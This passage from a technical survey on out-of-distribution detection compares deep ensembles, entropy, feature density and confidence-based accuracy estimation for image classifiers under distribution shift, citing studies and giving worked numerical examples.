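Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, applied this test to ensembles. They used 137 CIFAR-10 models with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet models, each with a different architecture. Each ensemble combined four networks, and some ensembles used one architecture while others used several. The shifted data included ImageNetV2 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.

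The ensembles followed the same trend in accuracy as the single networks, and the coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. Abe and colleagues also saw no discernible difference between ensembles and single networks when they plotted NLL or Brier score. Mixing architectures did not help, and models with Monte Carlo dropout followed the trend too. Under the strongest corruptions, the single networks' results no longer fell along a clear line, but the ensembles' results still overlapped with them.

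The evidence on calibration is weaker. A network's ECE on ID data barely predicted its ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend to compare ensembles against. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, ensembles had somewhat lower ECE than the single networks. Abe and colleagues relied mainly on a squared version of calibration error, which gave a clear trend for CIFAR-10. But for ImageNet, the ID values explained only 11% of the variation in the ImageNetV2 values, so it means little that ensembles did not depart from that trend.

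This control depends on a stable trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels and irrelevant features in the training data can break the trend or even reverse it, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse on shifted data. Under this control, a method that improves ID and OOD results together along the trend line also has zero effective robustness, even if it is the easiest way to improve both. Abe and colleagues accept this and still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network.

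Accuracy is undefined for inputs from new classes, but one could plot AUROC or the rise in entropy against in-distribution accuracy in the same way.

### Holding member uncertainty fixed

A common explanation for ensembles' high uncertainty on OOD data is that the members disagree more where the training data constrain them less. Abe and colleagues tested it input by input, using a quadratic measure of uncertainty:

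U(p) = 1 − Σ p_k².

This is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the prediction differ. It is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.9 for a uniform prediction over ten classes. Like entropy, it splits into two parts:

U(average prediction) = average U of the members + variance.

The variance here is computed for each class probability across members, then summed over the classes. If two members predict 90/10 and 10/90, each has a U of 0.18. Their average prediction is 50/50, with a U of 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32.

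Abe and colleagues measured both parts for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. Variance was higher on OOD data than on ID data, as the common explanation predicts. But the difference almost vanished when they compared inputs with the same average member uncertainty. It was about 1% in their main examples, and a few percent or not statistically significant in most others. There were isolated exceptions, such as one architecture under the strongest Gaussian noise. They reached the same conclusion when they replaced U with entropy and variance with ensemble disagreement.

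Both findings can hold at once, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose variance averages 0.02 on inputs where the members' own uncertainty is low and 0.10 on inputs where it is high, whether the data are ID or OOD. If the members' uncertainty is high on 10% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, mean variance is 0.028 on ID data and 0.060 on OOD data. Mean variance is more than twice as high on OOD data, but it adds no information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

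This control is strict because the members' uncertainty itself responds to unfamiliar inputs, so holding it fixed removes that response and everything that varies with it. The result therefore means that variance adds little beyond member uncertainty, but variance on its own may still separate ID from OOD data. Variance is also limited by the number of classes. With ten classes, total U cannot exceed 0.9, so variance cannot exceed 0.9 minus the average member uncertainty. If all members' predictions are close to uniform, variance must be small on any kind of data.

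Abe and colleagues show that variance need not be nearly equal, using a Gaussian process, for which exact Bayesian inference is feasible. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5 and made predictions from −5 to 5. Its posterior variance, the counterpart of ensemble variance, was much higher below 0, where it had no training data, even among predictions with the same noise level. They conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a Bayesian posterior.

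The contrast may also depend on the choice of data. The Gaussian process predicted far outside the range of its training points, whereas the networks' OOD images were new photographs or corrupted copies from the original classes. Networks still classify many such images correctly, so a large increase in disagreement would often be inappropriate. These experiments did not include inputs from new classes.

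### Four small networks against one wide one

Variance also measures how much ensembling improves a prediction. If the Brier score is summed over classes, an ensemble's score on any input is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance. Abe and colleagues asked whether a larger single network would improve the same predictions.

They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a version with wider layers. The two were closely matched.

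| | Ensemble of four | One wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% | 86.26% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | about 0.084 | about 0.084 |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10.1 | about 0.210 | about 0.210 |

For every image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much an ensemble and a wide network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the wide network improved largely the same predictions as the ensemble. From this, Abe and colleagues infer that ensemble variance indicates how much a prediction would gain from extra capacity.

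The correlations overstate the similarity because both gains are measured from the same ResNet-18's score. If the three scores on each image were independent and equally variable, the gains would still have a correlation of 0.5. Abe and colleagues partly dealt with this by running the same comparison on two similarly accurate single networks and on two similarly accurate ensembles. They found no significant difference between those pairs and the mixed pair. The test also uses labels, so it measures prediction quality on shifted images and cannot show that the two alternatives have the same entropy on new classes.

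A large network is a fair comparison for an ensemble only if it is equally accurate. The wider CIFAR-10 network that Ovadia and colleagues tried did not meet this condition, because it remained less accurate than their ensemble under medium and heavy shift.

### New classes at ImageNet scale

Xia and Bouganis studied ensembles on new-class inputs in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets, from related ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. The table gives false-positive rates at 95% detection (lower is better) for several scores, both averaged over all nine sets and for just iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs.

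| Score | Average over OOD sets | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Entropy of the ensemble's average prediction | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Average entropy of the members | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Energy of a single network | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Average energy of the members | 43.4% | 40.1% |

Disagreement was the worst score in the table, and on some OOD sets its false-positive rate was 30 to 40 percentage points higher than that of single-network entropy. Xia and Bouganis explain that the individual members already had high entropy on many of the OOD images, which limited how much they could disagree. As Abe and colleagues also found, disagreement at a given level of member entropy was similar on ID and OOD images, though slightly higher on pictures of textures. Disagreement did best on ImageNet-O, whose images were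 chosen because a trained network classified them confidently, and members can disagree strongly when they are confident.

Even when the score left out disagreement between members, ensembling still helped, as the members' average entropy detected OOD inputs better than the entropy of one network. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each member as a separate OOD detector that makes its own mistakes. For example, if one member gives two OOD images entropies of 0.2 and 1.6 nats, and another gives them 1.6 and 0.2, each member misses one image at a threshold of 0.7. Both averages are 0.9, so the ensemble detects both images.

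If this explanation is right, averaging should also improve other scores. It did for energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. But the ensemble also classified more accurately, with an error of 16.3% compared with an average of 19.0% for its members, so these results don't show whether a single network with an error of 16.3% would detect new classes as well as the ensemble.

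Accuracy does not affect the comparison between disagreement and the ensemble's own entropy, because both scores accompany the same predicted labels. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) made this comparison in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*. They simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members on a mixture of ordinary and shifted inputs and, for each score, selected the highest-scoring 10% of inputs for review. The share of the ensemble's errors caught was 13 to 65 percentage points lower with disagreement than with entropy.

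In most of their simulations, ensemble members scattered more on shifted inputs, which raised disagreement even where the average prediction was confident and correct. For a closely related model, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that adding members makes shifted inputs easier to detect from the scatter, while the most that scatter can add to error detection shrinks in proportion to 1/M for M members. A score can therefore become better at detecting shift without becoming much better at detecting errors. However, the simulations assume this extra scatter, and the image experiments suggest that real ensembles often lack it once member uncertainty is held fixed.

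### The dispute over what ensembles add

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) offers a theory for the earlier results. Cunningham and Pleiss also co-wrote the 2022 study. The paper analyses random-feature regressors, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. If each ensemble member has more features than there are training examples and is trained without regularisation, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a little regularisation, the predictions are nearly the same.

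So the variance among members equals the expected squared difference between a finite model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity. It also matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty if the features are Gaussian, but not in general.

On this account, ensemble disagreement should shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports this for simple networks trained on MNIST, whose accuracy stayed stable as they became wider. The mean difference in uncertainty between MNIST and FashionMNIST also fell, while the AUROC improved slightly. Ranking these networks by the mean difference would have favoured the narrow ones, although the wide ones separated the two datasets at least as well. Matching accuracy would not prevent this mistake, so comparisons should check capacity too.

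Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend the usual interpretation of disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training data, using several random seeds for each, to estimate two parts of epistemic uncertainty, one from the choice of data and one from the randomness of training. Across four image and text tasks, the data part was only 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the randomness part. An ordinary ensemble's disagreement was 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the randomness part, and the two ranked inputs similarly, so ensembles captured most of the estimated uncertainty.

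The two accounts differ mainly in their assumptions about model capacity. Jain and Bates prove that their estimate approaches the Bayesian value if the model can represent the true probabilities, but they acknowledge that this condition is doubtful for neural networks. Dern and colleagues attribute disagreement to limited capacity, which Jain and Bates's assumption rules out. Jain and Bates also ran their experiments on each dataset's own test inputs, so their results do not contradict the finding that disagreement adds little on OOD data.

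*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives evidence against a different claim, that a larger single model can always replace an ensemble. It divides a model's avoidable loss into a part that ensembling removes and a part that remains because the members share it. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster, so ensembling removes a growing fraction of the avoidable loss. The fitted exponents for the Qwen models, 0.118 and 0.276, imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the removable part by about 24% and the shared part by about 47%.

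At an equal budget, most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model, though the gap narrowed with size. On specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, some ensembles overtook the larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see this as evidence against Abe and colleagues' conclusion.

The ensemble's advantage depends on training its members separately. The fitted curve predicts that an ensemble loses about 63% of its diversity if its members share the first half of their training. This supports Seligmann and colleagues' suspicion that ensembles built from one pretrained network fail because their members are too alike.

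When training data is limited, there may be no single model as good as the ensemble to compare it with. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens and tuned the regularisation for each size. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 for a single model as its size increased, and 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models as members were added. Three members were enough to get below 3.43. They measured loss on ordinary text, so their result does not show whether ensembles give better uncertainty estimates on OOD data. But where no single model can reach the ensemble's loss, a matched comparison has to use a weaker ensemble, with fewer or smaller members.

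## When a rise in entropy, or its absence, misleads

The rise in entropy shows how much more spread out a model's predictions are on OOD data than on ID test data, but not why. A batch of difficult but ordinary inputs can raise mean entropy as much as a batch of unfamiliar ones. If entropy stays the same, the model may be overconfident, or its predictions may be correct. We can't tell which explanation is correct from entropy alone, even with a sound ID baseline and equally accurate models.

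### Ambiguous inputs from the training distribution

Some ID inputs fit more than one class, and a good model should be unsure about them. Its entropy on these inputs can be as high as on unfamiliar ones. Malinin and Gales demonstrated this with synthetic data from three classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points. With a standard deviation of 1, the clouds did not overlap, and a small network trained on them had low entropy on the data and high entropy elsewhere. With a standard deviation of 4, the clouds overlapped, and entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the training data.

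Malinin and Gales used a prior network, which outputs a positive number α for each class. The probability of each class is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. In a three-class problem, α values of 1, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as 100, 100 and 100, so the entropy is 1.10 nats in both cases. The sum of 300 indicates certainty that the classes are equally likely, which is appropriate for an ambiguous input, while the sum of 3 means the network has little basis for any particular set of probabilities.

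Ordinary training doesn't determine the sum of the α values, because only their ratios affect the probabilities. Malinin and Gales therefore trained the network to give large sums on ID data and small ones on a sample of OOD data. They scored inputs by differential entropy, which measures how widely the plausible sets of class probabilities are spread. This score was low throughout the training data, including where the classes overlap, and high outside it.

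They repeated the comparison on MNIST digits, with Omniglot's handwritten characters as OOD data. To make the digits ambiguous, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to pixels scaled from −1 to 1, during both training and testing.

| Score | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.988 | 0.584 |
| Disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.993 | 0.791 |
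| Differential entropy, prior network | 1.000 | 0.998 |

With noise, entropy was little better than guessing. The noisy images still contained enough information to tell the two datasets apart, since the prior network did so almost perfectly. But the prior network had an advantage because it was the only model trained on OOD examples.

### Dirty-MNIST

Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, introduced Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that includes ambiguous digits. They argue that predictive entropy is unsuitable for OOD detection because it misclassifies such inputs as unfamiliar. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes how they built the dataset.

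To build Dirty-MNIST, its creators used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. Mixing the codes of two different digits produces an image between them, such as a cross between a 4 and a 9. They used an ensemble trained on ordinary MNIST to compute class probabilities for each image, then drew several labels from these probabilities. They used the ensemble's disagreement to filter out images that resembled no digit, and balanced the selection to keep a range of entropies in every class. Dirty-MNIST combines the resulting 60,000 training and 10,000 test images with equal numbers of ordinary digits.

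Mukhoti and colleagues then trained three new networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested them on pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The last column of the table gives results for feature density, the alternative they propose.

| Network | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

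All three networks' entropies on clothing overlapped heavily with their correctly high entropies on ambiguous digits. Poor calibration does not explain this overlap, as each network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only about 2% on Dirty-MNIST.

Curated benchmarks hide this problem because they contain few ambiguous inputs. AUROC against a mixed ID set is the weighted average of the AUROCs against each part. Suppose entropy separates clothing perfectly from clean digits but has an AUROC of only 0.68 against ambiguous ones. The overall AUROC is then 1.00 if all the digits are clean, 0.84 if half are ambiguous, and 0.69 if there are 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one.

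*A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes the most popular in-distribution datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) as carefully curated and reliably annotated. Datasets collected for practical use have more labelling errors and more images that even experts cannot label with certainty.

Some ImageNet photographs are ambiguous too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined photographs that human annotators had given more than one valid label. Models were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs. Scores based on the logits, such as entropy, separated these ambiguous photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

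### Feature density as a separate measure

Feature density measures unfamiliarity directly, so entropy is needed only to measure ambiguity. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues collect the feature vector that the network computes for each training image before its final layer. They fit one Gaussian to the vectors of each class and add the Gaussians, weighted by class frequency. The density of a new input's features under this sum shows how typical they are of the training data. Fitting the Gaussians requires no OOD examples.

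Density and entropy together distinguish three cases. If density is low, the input is unfamiliar and its class probabilities are unreliable. If density and entropy are both high, the input is familiar but ambiguous. If density is high and entropy is low, the prediction can be accepted.

The method fails if the network maps unfamiliar and familiar inputs to the same features, because density then looks normal on the unfamiliar ones. Training can cause this fault, called feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can magnify differences. LeNet and VGG-16 have no residual connections, which may explain their weaker results on Dirty-MNIST.

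The advantage of feature density was usually smaller on standard benchmarks. The table compares AUROCs for a Wide-ResNet on the CIFAR tasks and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| ID → OOD data | Entropy, one network | Feature density | Entropy, ensemble | Disagreement, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
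| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |

The largest gain, on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, came partly from training with spectral normalisation, which was used for the density column but not for the first column. Entropy from the normalised network had an AUROC of 0.854, so using density instead added only about two points. On ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool a trained network, even density was not much better than guessing.

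Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the two measures in active learning, where a model repeatedly selects unlabelled examples for people to label. They started with 20 labelled digits and selected five more at a time from a pool of 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When a single network's entropy guided the selection, test accuracy peaked at about 50%. With feature density, accuracy reached 70% at 240 labelled digits. Ensemble disagreement also did well, and feature density outperformed the ensemble's entropy.

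Disagreement therefore seems more useful on ambiguous data than on curated benchmarks, where neither mutual information nor D'Angelo and Fortuin's disagreement score reliably beat entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that if the data contain little ambiguity, total entropy already measures epistemic uncertainty well. According to *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021), some researchers explicitly exclude aleatoric uncertainty from their OOD scores, while others, including Ovadia and colleagues, include it by using total entropy.

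### Confident predictions on new classes

Entropy can also be low on inputs from new classes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish them. If an aeroplane has some features typical of dogs, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs. Entropy measures uncertainty about which class fits best, whereas OOD detection requires knowing whether the input comes from a different distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes softmax probabilities as relative scores among the known classes.

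The behaviour of ensembles implies that a single network can have lower entropy on an OOD input than on an in-distribution one. Suppose an ensemble has a total entropy of 0.69 nats on both an ambiguous digit (in-distribution) and a picture of a shirt (OOD). Subtracting the members' disagreement, 0.05 on the digit and 0.60 on the shirt, leaves average member entropies of 0.64 and 0.09. At least one member must have lower entropy on the shirt than on the digit. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that a single network's entropy on OOD inputs can be low, high or anything in between.

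Li and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 to distinguish cars from trucks and showed it dogs, which it classified as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. They also found that, for ImageNet models, every logit-based score performed close to chance on a set of striped textures.

They also tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD datasets, with thresholds set to accept 95% of the ID images. The confidence thresholds wrongly accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and the averages for entropy and two other logit-based scores were all above 60%.

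Feature density does not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because the training task did not require the model to tell them apart. A distance score based on Gaussians fitted to the features had an AUROC of 0.537.

Li and colleagues also found that estimating feature density better did not mean better detection. They fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's features, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The Gaussians described the ID features less well as a result, yet detection of new-class images improved steadily.

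### Scale, ensembles and training with outliers

Larger models still make confident errors, though fewer of them. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of new classes, confidence-based detection wrongly accepted 77% of images as in-distribution with a ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features to find out how much of the remaining error was due to the features. For the largest model, 1 minus the classifier's AUROC was still above 5%. They call this error irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might do better. A larger part of the total error came from detectors that failed to use differences already present in the features.

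Across 54 models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better detection. But the AUROC was much higher for some models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come. Their pretraining data had included the supposedly new classes, so their results do not show how well they would detect classes absent from all their training data.

The problem persists in more recent tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set and tests eight supervised models, including DINOv3-7B, with 21 detectors. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, every combination of model and detector accepted most of the OOD images.

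Li and colleagues also argue against relying on epistemic uncertainty, which ensemble disagreement is meant to measure. With unlimited ID data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes. But unfamiliar inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot measure unfamiliarity. They supported this with an experiment on a ResNet-18 with fixed features and a Bayesian final layer. As they added training data, the model got worse at detecting OOD inputs, and its performance approached that of a model with a single set of weights.

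This experiment is weak evidence about deep ensembles. Enough data can determine the weights of a single linear layer, but full networks with very different weights can agree on every ID input and still disagree elsewhere, so more ID data may not remove that disagreement. Tests on real ensembles give stronger evidence against relying on them. For example, Abe and colleagues found that ensemble variance was similar on ID and OOD inputs with the same member uncertainty.

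Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the model to predict a uniform distribution on a set of OOD examples. Li and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most new-class datasets but not on MNIST, whose images looked very different from the outlier photographs. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted images and also fell on CIFAR-10 itself, so the method would have looked like an improvement only if the new-class results were considered alone.

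Adding a "none of these" class had a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which were more like the porcupines.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) traces part of the problem to training on class labels alone, which discards features that do not help tell the classes apart. A change in those features barely affects the network's internal representation. Training with guidance from a second, "teacher" network reduced the average false-positive rate at 95% detection from 52.7% to 41.7% for an energy score, and from 25.6% to 13.9% for a feature-distance score. These results are for a ResNet-50 and images from outside the training domain. Detecting new classes within a single domain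 remains largely unsolved, according to the paper.

Balachandran (2026) independently found a similar gap between ordinary detectors and classifiers trained with OOD labels. *Decodable but Not Detectable* compares detectors across 19 settings with images, documents and text. A linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples separated the two with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector without OOD labels matched its performance. Balachandran adds that some apparent failures come from badly constructed benchmarks and disappear once the benchmark is corrected.

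The argument of Li and colleagues rules out a guarantee that entropy will detect new classes, but entropy can still be useful. With the single Wide-ResNet, it detected SVHN inputs with an AUROC of 0.944. That result gives little assurance about other new classes, whose features may happen to match those of a known class.

### When low entropy is correct

A shift can change an input's appearance without removing the evidence for its class. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the lawn behind it is brown instead of green, so a model that ignores the lawn should be as certain as before. Developers often aim for this by training on cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of images. Li and colleagues point out that this aim conflicts with using the same predictions to detect such changes.

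A missing rise in entropy is therefore a fault only if accuracy fell or none of the model's classes applies. Even if accuracy fell, an underconfident model may already have been uncertain enough. An unnecessary rise is also a problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It makes few errors on the cases it accepts, but it accepts too few to be useful.

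How much uncertainty should rise can therefore depend on the corruption. Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well uncertainty scores separated corrupted CIFAR-10 images from the originals. For images with altered brightness, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 for all four methods, even at the highest strength. For glass blur, which distorts the outlines of objects, it was above 0.8 at every strength. The low AUROC for brightness would be a fault only if the altered brightness had made the networks less accurate.

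One of Li and colleagues' own examples is open to the same doubt. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An entropy threshold that accepted 95% of its in-distribution test data also accepted 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset based on photograph captions. Li and colleagues count these as detection failures, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of BART's confident answers may have been correct. Only BART's accuracy on SNLI could show whether its low entropy was justified.

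Benchmark errors can also make correct predictions look like failures. According to Balachandran, earlier work found that more than half the images in some widely used OOD test sets showed objects from ID classes. Balachandran found a related error in a document benchmark that treated memos as OOD although the model had trained on memos. A detector that used the network's internal representations had an AUROC of 0.326, which rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model. The same error can make entropy misleading, since a model should have low entropy on a class it has learned.

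Labelling a random sample of the shifted inputs is the most direct way to check whether low entropy is justified. With 200 labels and an accuracy of 94%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A sample of this size can distinguish a harmless shift from a fall in accuracy to 80%, but not from a fall to 92%.

### Changes in the mix of inputs

Mean entropy also depends on the proportion of easy and hard cases in a test set. For example, a specialist clinic may see a higher proportion of borderline cases than the hospital that supplied a model's training data, even if both see the same types of case. The clinic's data count as OOD because their distribution is different, but the individual inputs could all be familiar.

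Suppose a ten-class model has a mean entropy of 0.10 nats on easy inputs and 1.10 nats on hard ones, and the in-distribution test set is 90% easy. Its mean entropy is then 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.20 nats. The table compares this test set with three others.

| Test set | Share of easy inputs | Entropy, easy | Entropy, hard | Mean entropy | Entropy rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID test set | 90% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 | – |
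| More hard cases | 60% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Noisy images, same mix | 90% | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Noisy images, no hard cases | 0% hard, 100% easy | 0.20 | – | 0.20 | 0 |

Adding hard inputs raises mean entropy by 0.30 nats, although the model is no less certain about either group. Noisy images with the original mix produce the same rise, but because entropy increases within both groups. In the last row, the model's entropy on easy inputs has doubled, but mean entropy stays the same because there are no hard inputs.

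AUROC has the same problem. Suppose every hard input has higher entropy than every easy one, and entropies within each group have the same distribution in both sets. The set with more hard inputs then has an AUROC of 0.65 against the ID test set, which could be mistaken for weak detection of unfamiliar inputs.

Accuracy would not show why entropy rose either. If the model is right on 98% of easy inputs and 65% of hard ones, raising the share of hard inputs from 10% to 40% lowers its accuracy from 94.7% to 84.8%. The higher entropy is then appropriate for a harder test set, but it is not evidence that the model can detect new kinds of input.

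Weighting each group's ID entropy by its share of the new test set separates the two effects. For the set with more hard cases, this gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.50 nats, so the change in mix accounts for the whole rise. For the noisy images without hard cases, it gives 0.10 nats. The observed mean is 0.20 nats, so the change in mix has hidden a rise of 0.10 nats within the easy group.

The groups must come from information other than the model's entropy, such as the hospital department, the camera or the number of labels that annotators considered valid. Grouping inputs by entropy would make almost any rise look like a change in the mix of inputs. Broad groups can hide changes within them, because a group of "hard" cases may contain harder cases than before.

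### What to measure beside entropy

The most useful additional measurement depends on the result that needs explaining.

| Result | Possible explanation | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD entropies overlap at high values | Many ID inputs are ambiguous | Feature density or ensemble disagreement, and entropy on ID inputs that annotators found ambiguous |
| Entropy is low on new classes | Their features resemble those of known classes | The share of each new class below the entropy threshold, and how well a linear classifier separates ID from OOD features |
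| Entropy does not rise on shifted inputs | The evidence for the class is intact | Accuracy and average confidence on a labelled sample |
| Mean entropy rises on a new test set | It contains more hard cases | Entropy within each group, and the ID mean reweighted to the new mix |

The linear classifier in the second row is only a diagnostic, because it needs labelled examples of the new classes. If it cannot separate the two sets of features, another score computed from them is unlikely to help much, and the network probably needs different training. If it separates them easily but entropy does not, a score that uses the features directly may work better.

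Almost perfect separation can also point to an error in the benchmark. Balachandran treats such separation as a warning sign when every detector that doesn't use OOD labels has an AUROC below 0.65 on the same data, because the supposedly new class may have been in the training data. In controlled tests, this rule identified 18 of 20 contaminated benchmarks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones.

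## How to estimate lost accuracy without labels

New data usually reach a deployed model long before anyone labels them. The developers know the model's accuracy, confidence and entropy on ID test data, but on the new data they can measure only confidence and entropy. Both tend to change as errors become more common, so the size of the change gives some indication of how much accuracy the model has lost. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested how well the lost accuracy can be estimated numerically from these changes.

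### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence (AC) on n new inputs,

AC = (1/n) Σ max_k p_k(x),

which equals accuracy if the model is calibrated on those inputs. Guillory and colleagues propose the difference of confidences (DoC), which also uses the ID data:

DoC = AC on ID data − AC on new data

estimated accuracy = ID accuracy − DoC.

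Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average confidence of 0.85 on ID data, and an average confidence of 0.70 on new data. If we use average confidence as the estimate, the predicted accuracy on the new data is 0.70. If we use the difference of confidences, we subtract the drop in confidence (0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15) from the ID accuracy and get 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The second estimate is lower because it corrects for the model's overconfidence of 0.05 on ID data.

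This correction is exact only if the model is equally overconfident on both datasets. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20 on the new data, true accuracy is 0.50, but DoC still predicts 0.65. In general, average confidence overestimates accuracy by the model's overconfidence on the new data, and DoC overestimates it by the increase in overconfidence from the ID data to the new data.

That growth can be much larger than the part that cancels. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Subtracting the baseline lowered the estimate by about 3.6 percentage points on most datasets, because the network's ID overconfidence is fixed. On sketches of ImageNet objects, this reduced the error from 22.3 to 18.8 points.

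Subtracting the baseline can make the estimate worse when a model is underconfident. Model H, from the discussion of newer image models, had 90% accuracy and 80% average confidence on ID data, and both fell to 70% under shift. Average confidence on the shifted data therefore gives the right accuracy, but DoC subtracts the 10-point drop in confidence from the 90% ID accuracy and predicts 80%.

### From an entropy difference to an accuracy

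Guillory and colleagues define the difference of average entropy (DoE) in the same way:

DoE = mean entropy on ID data − mean entropy on new data.

DoE is the mean in-distribution entropy minus the mean out-of-distribution entropy, so it is negative when entropy rises out of distribution. If mean entropy is 0.55 nats in distribution and 0.90 nats out of distribution, DoE is −0.35 nats.

A fall of 0.15 in average confidence can be read as a fall of 0.15 in accuracy, because the two are equal in a calibrated model. A rise of 0.35 nats in entropy can't be converted directly into a loss of accuracy. Even if a ten-class model's average confidence equals its accuracy, a mean entropy of 0.5 nats is compatible with any error rate from 9% to 36%, depending on how the model spreads its probabilities.

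Guillory and colleagues use regression to estimate how much accuracy a model loses per nat of added entropy. They measure the difference of entropies (DoE) and the loss of accuracy on several labelled datasets with known shifts, then fit a straight line. Suppose one corruption raises entropy by 0.25 nats and lowers accuracy by 10 points, and another raises entropy by 0.50 nats and lowers accuracy by 20 points. The fitted rate is 40 points per nat, so a rise of 0.35 nats on unlabelled data implies a loss of 14 points, from 80% to 66%. But if the new data are sketches, for which the true rate is 60 points per nat, accuracy actually falls by 21 points, to 59%.

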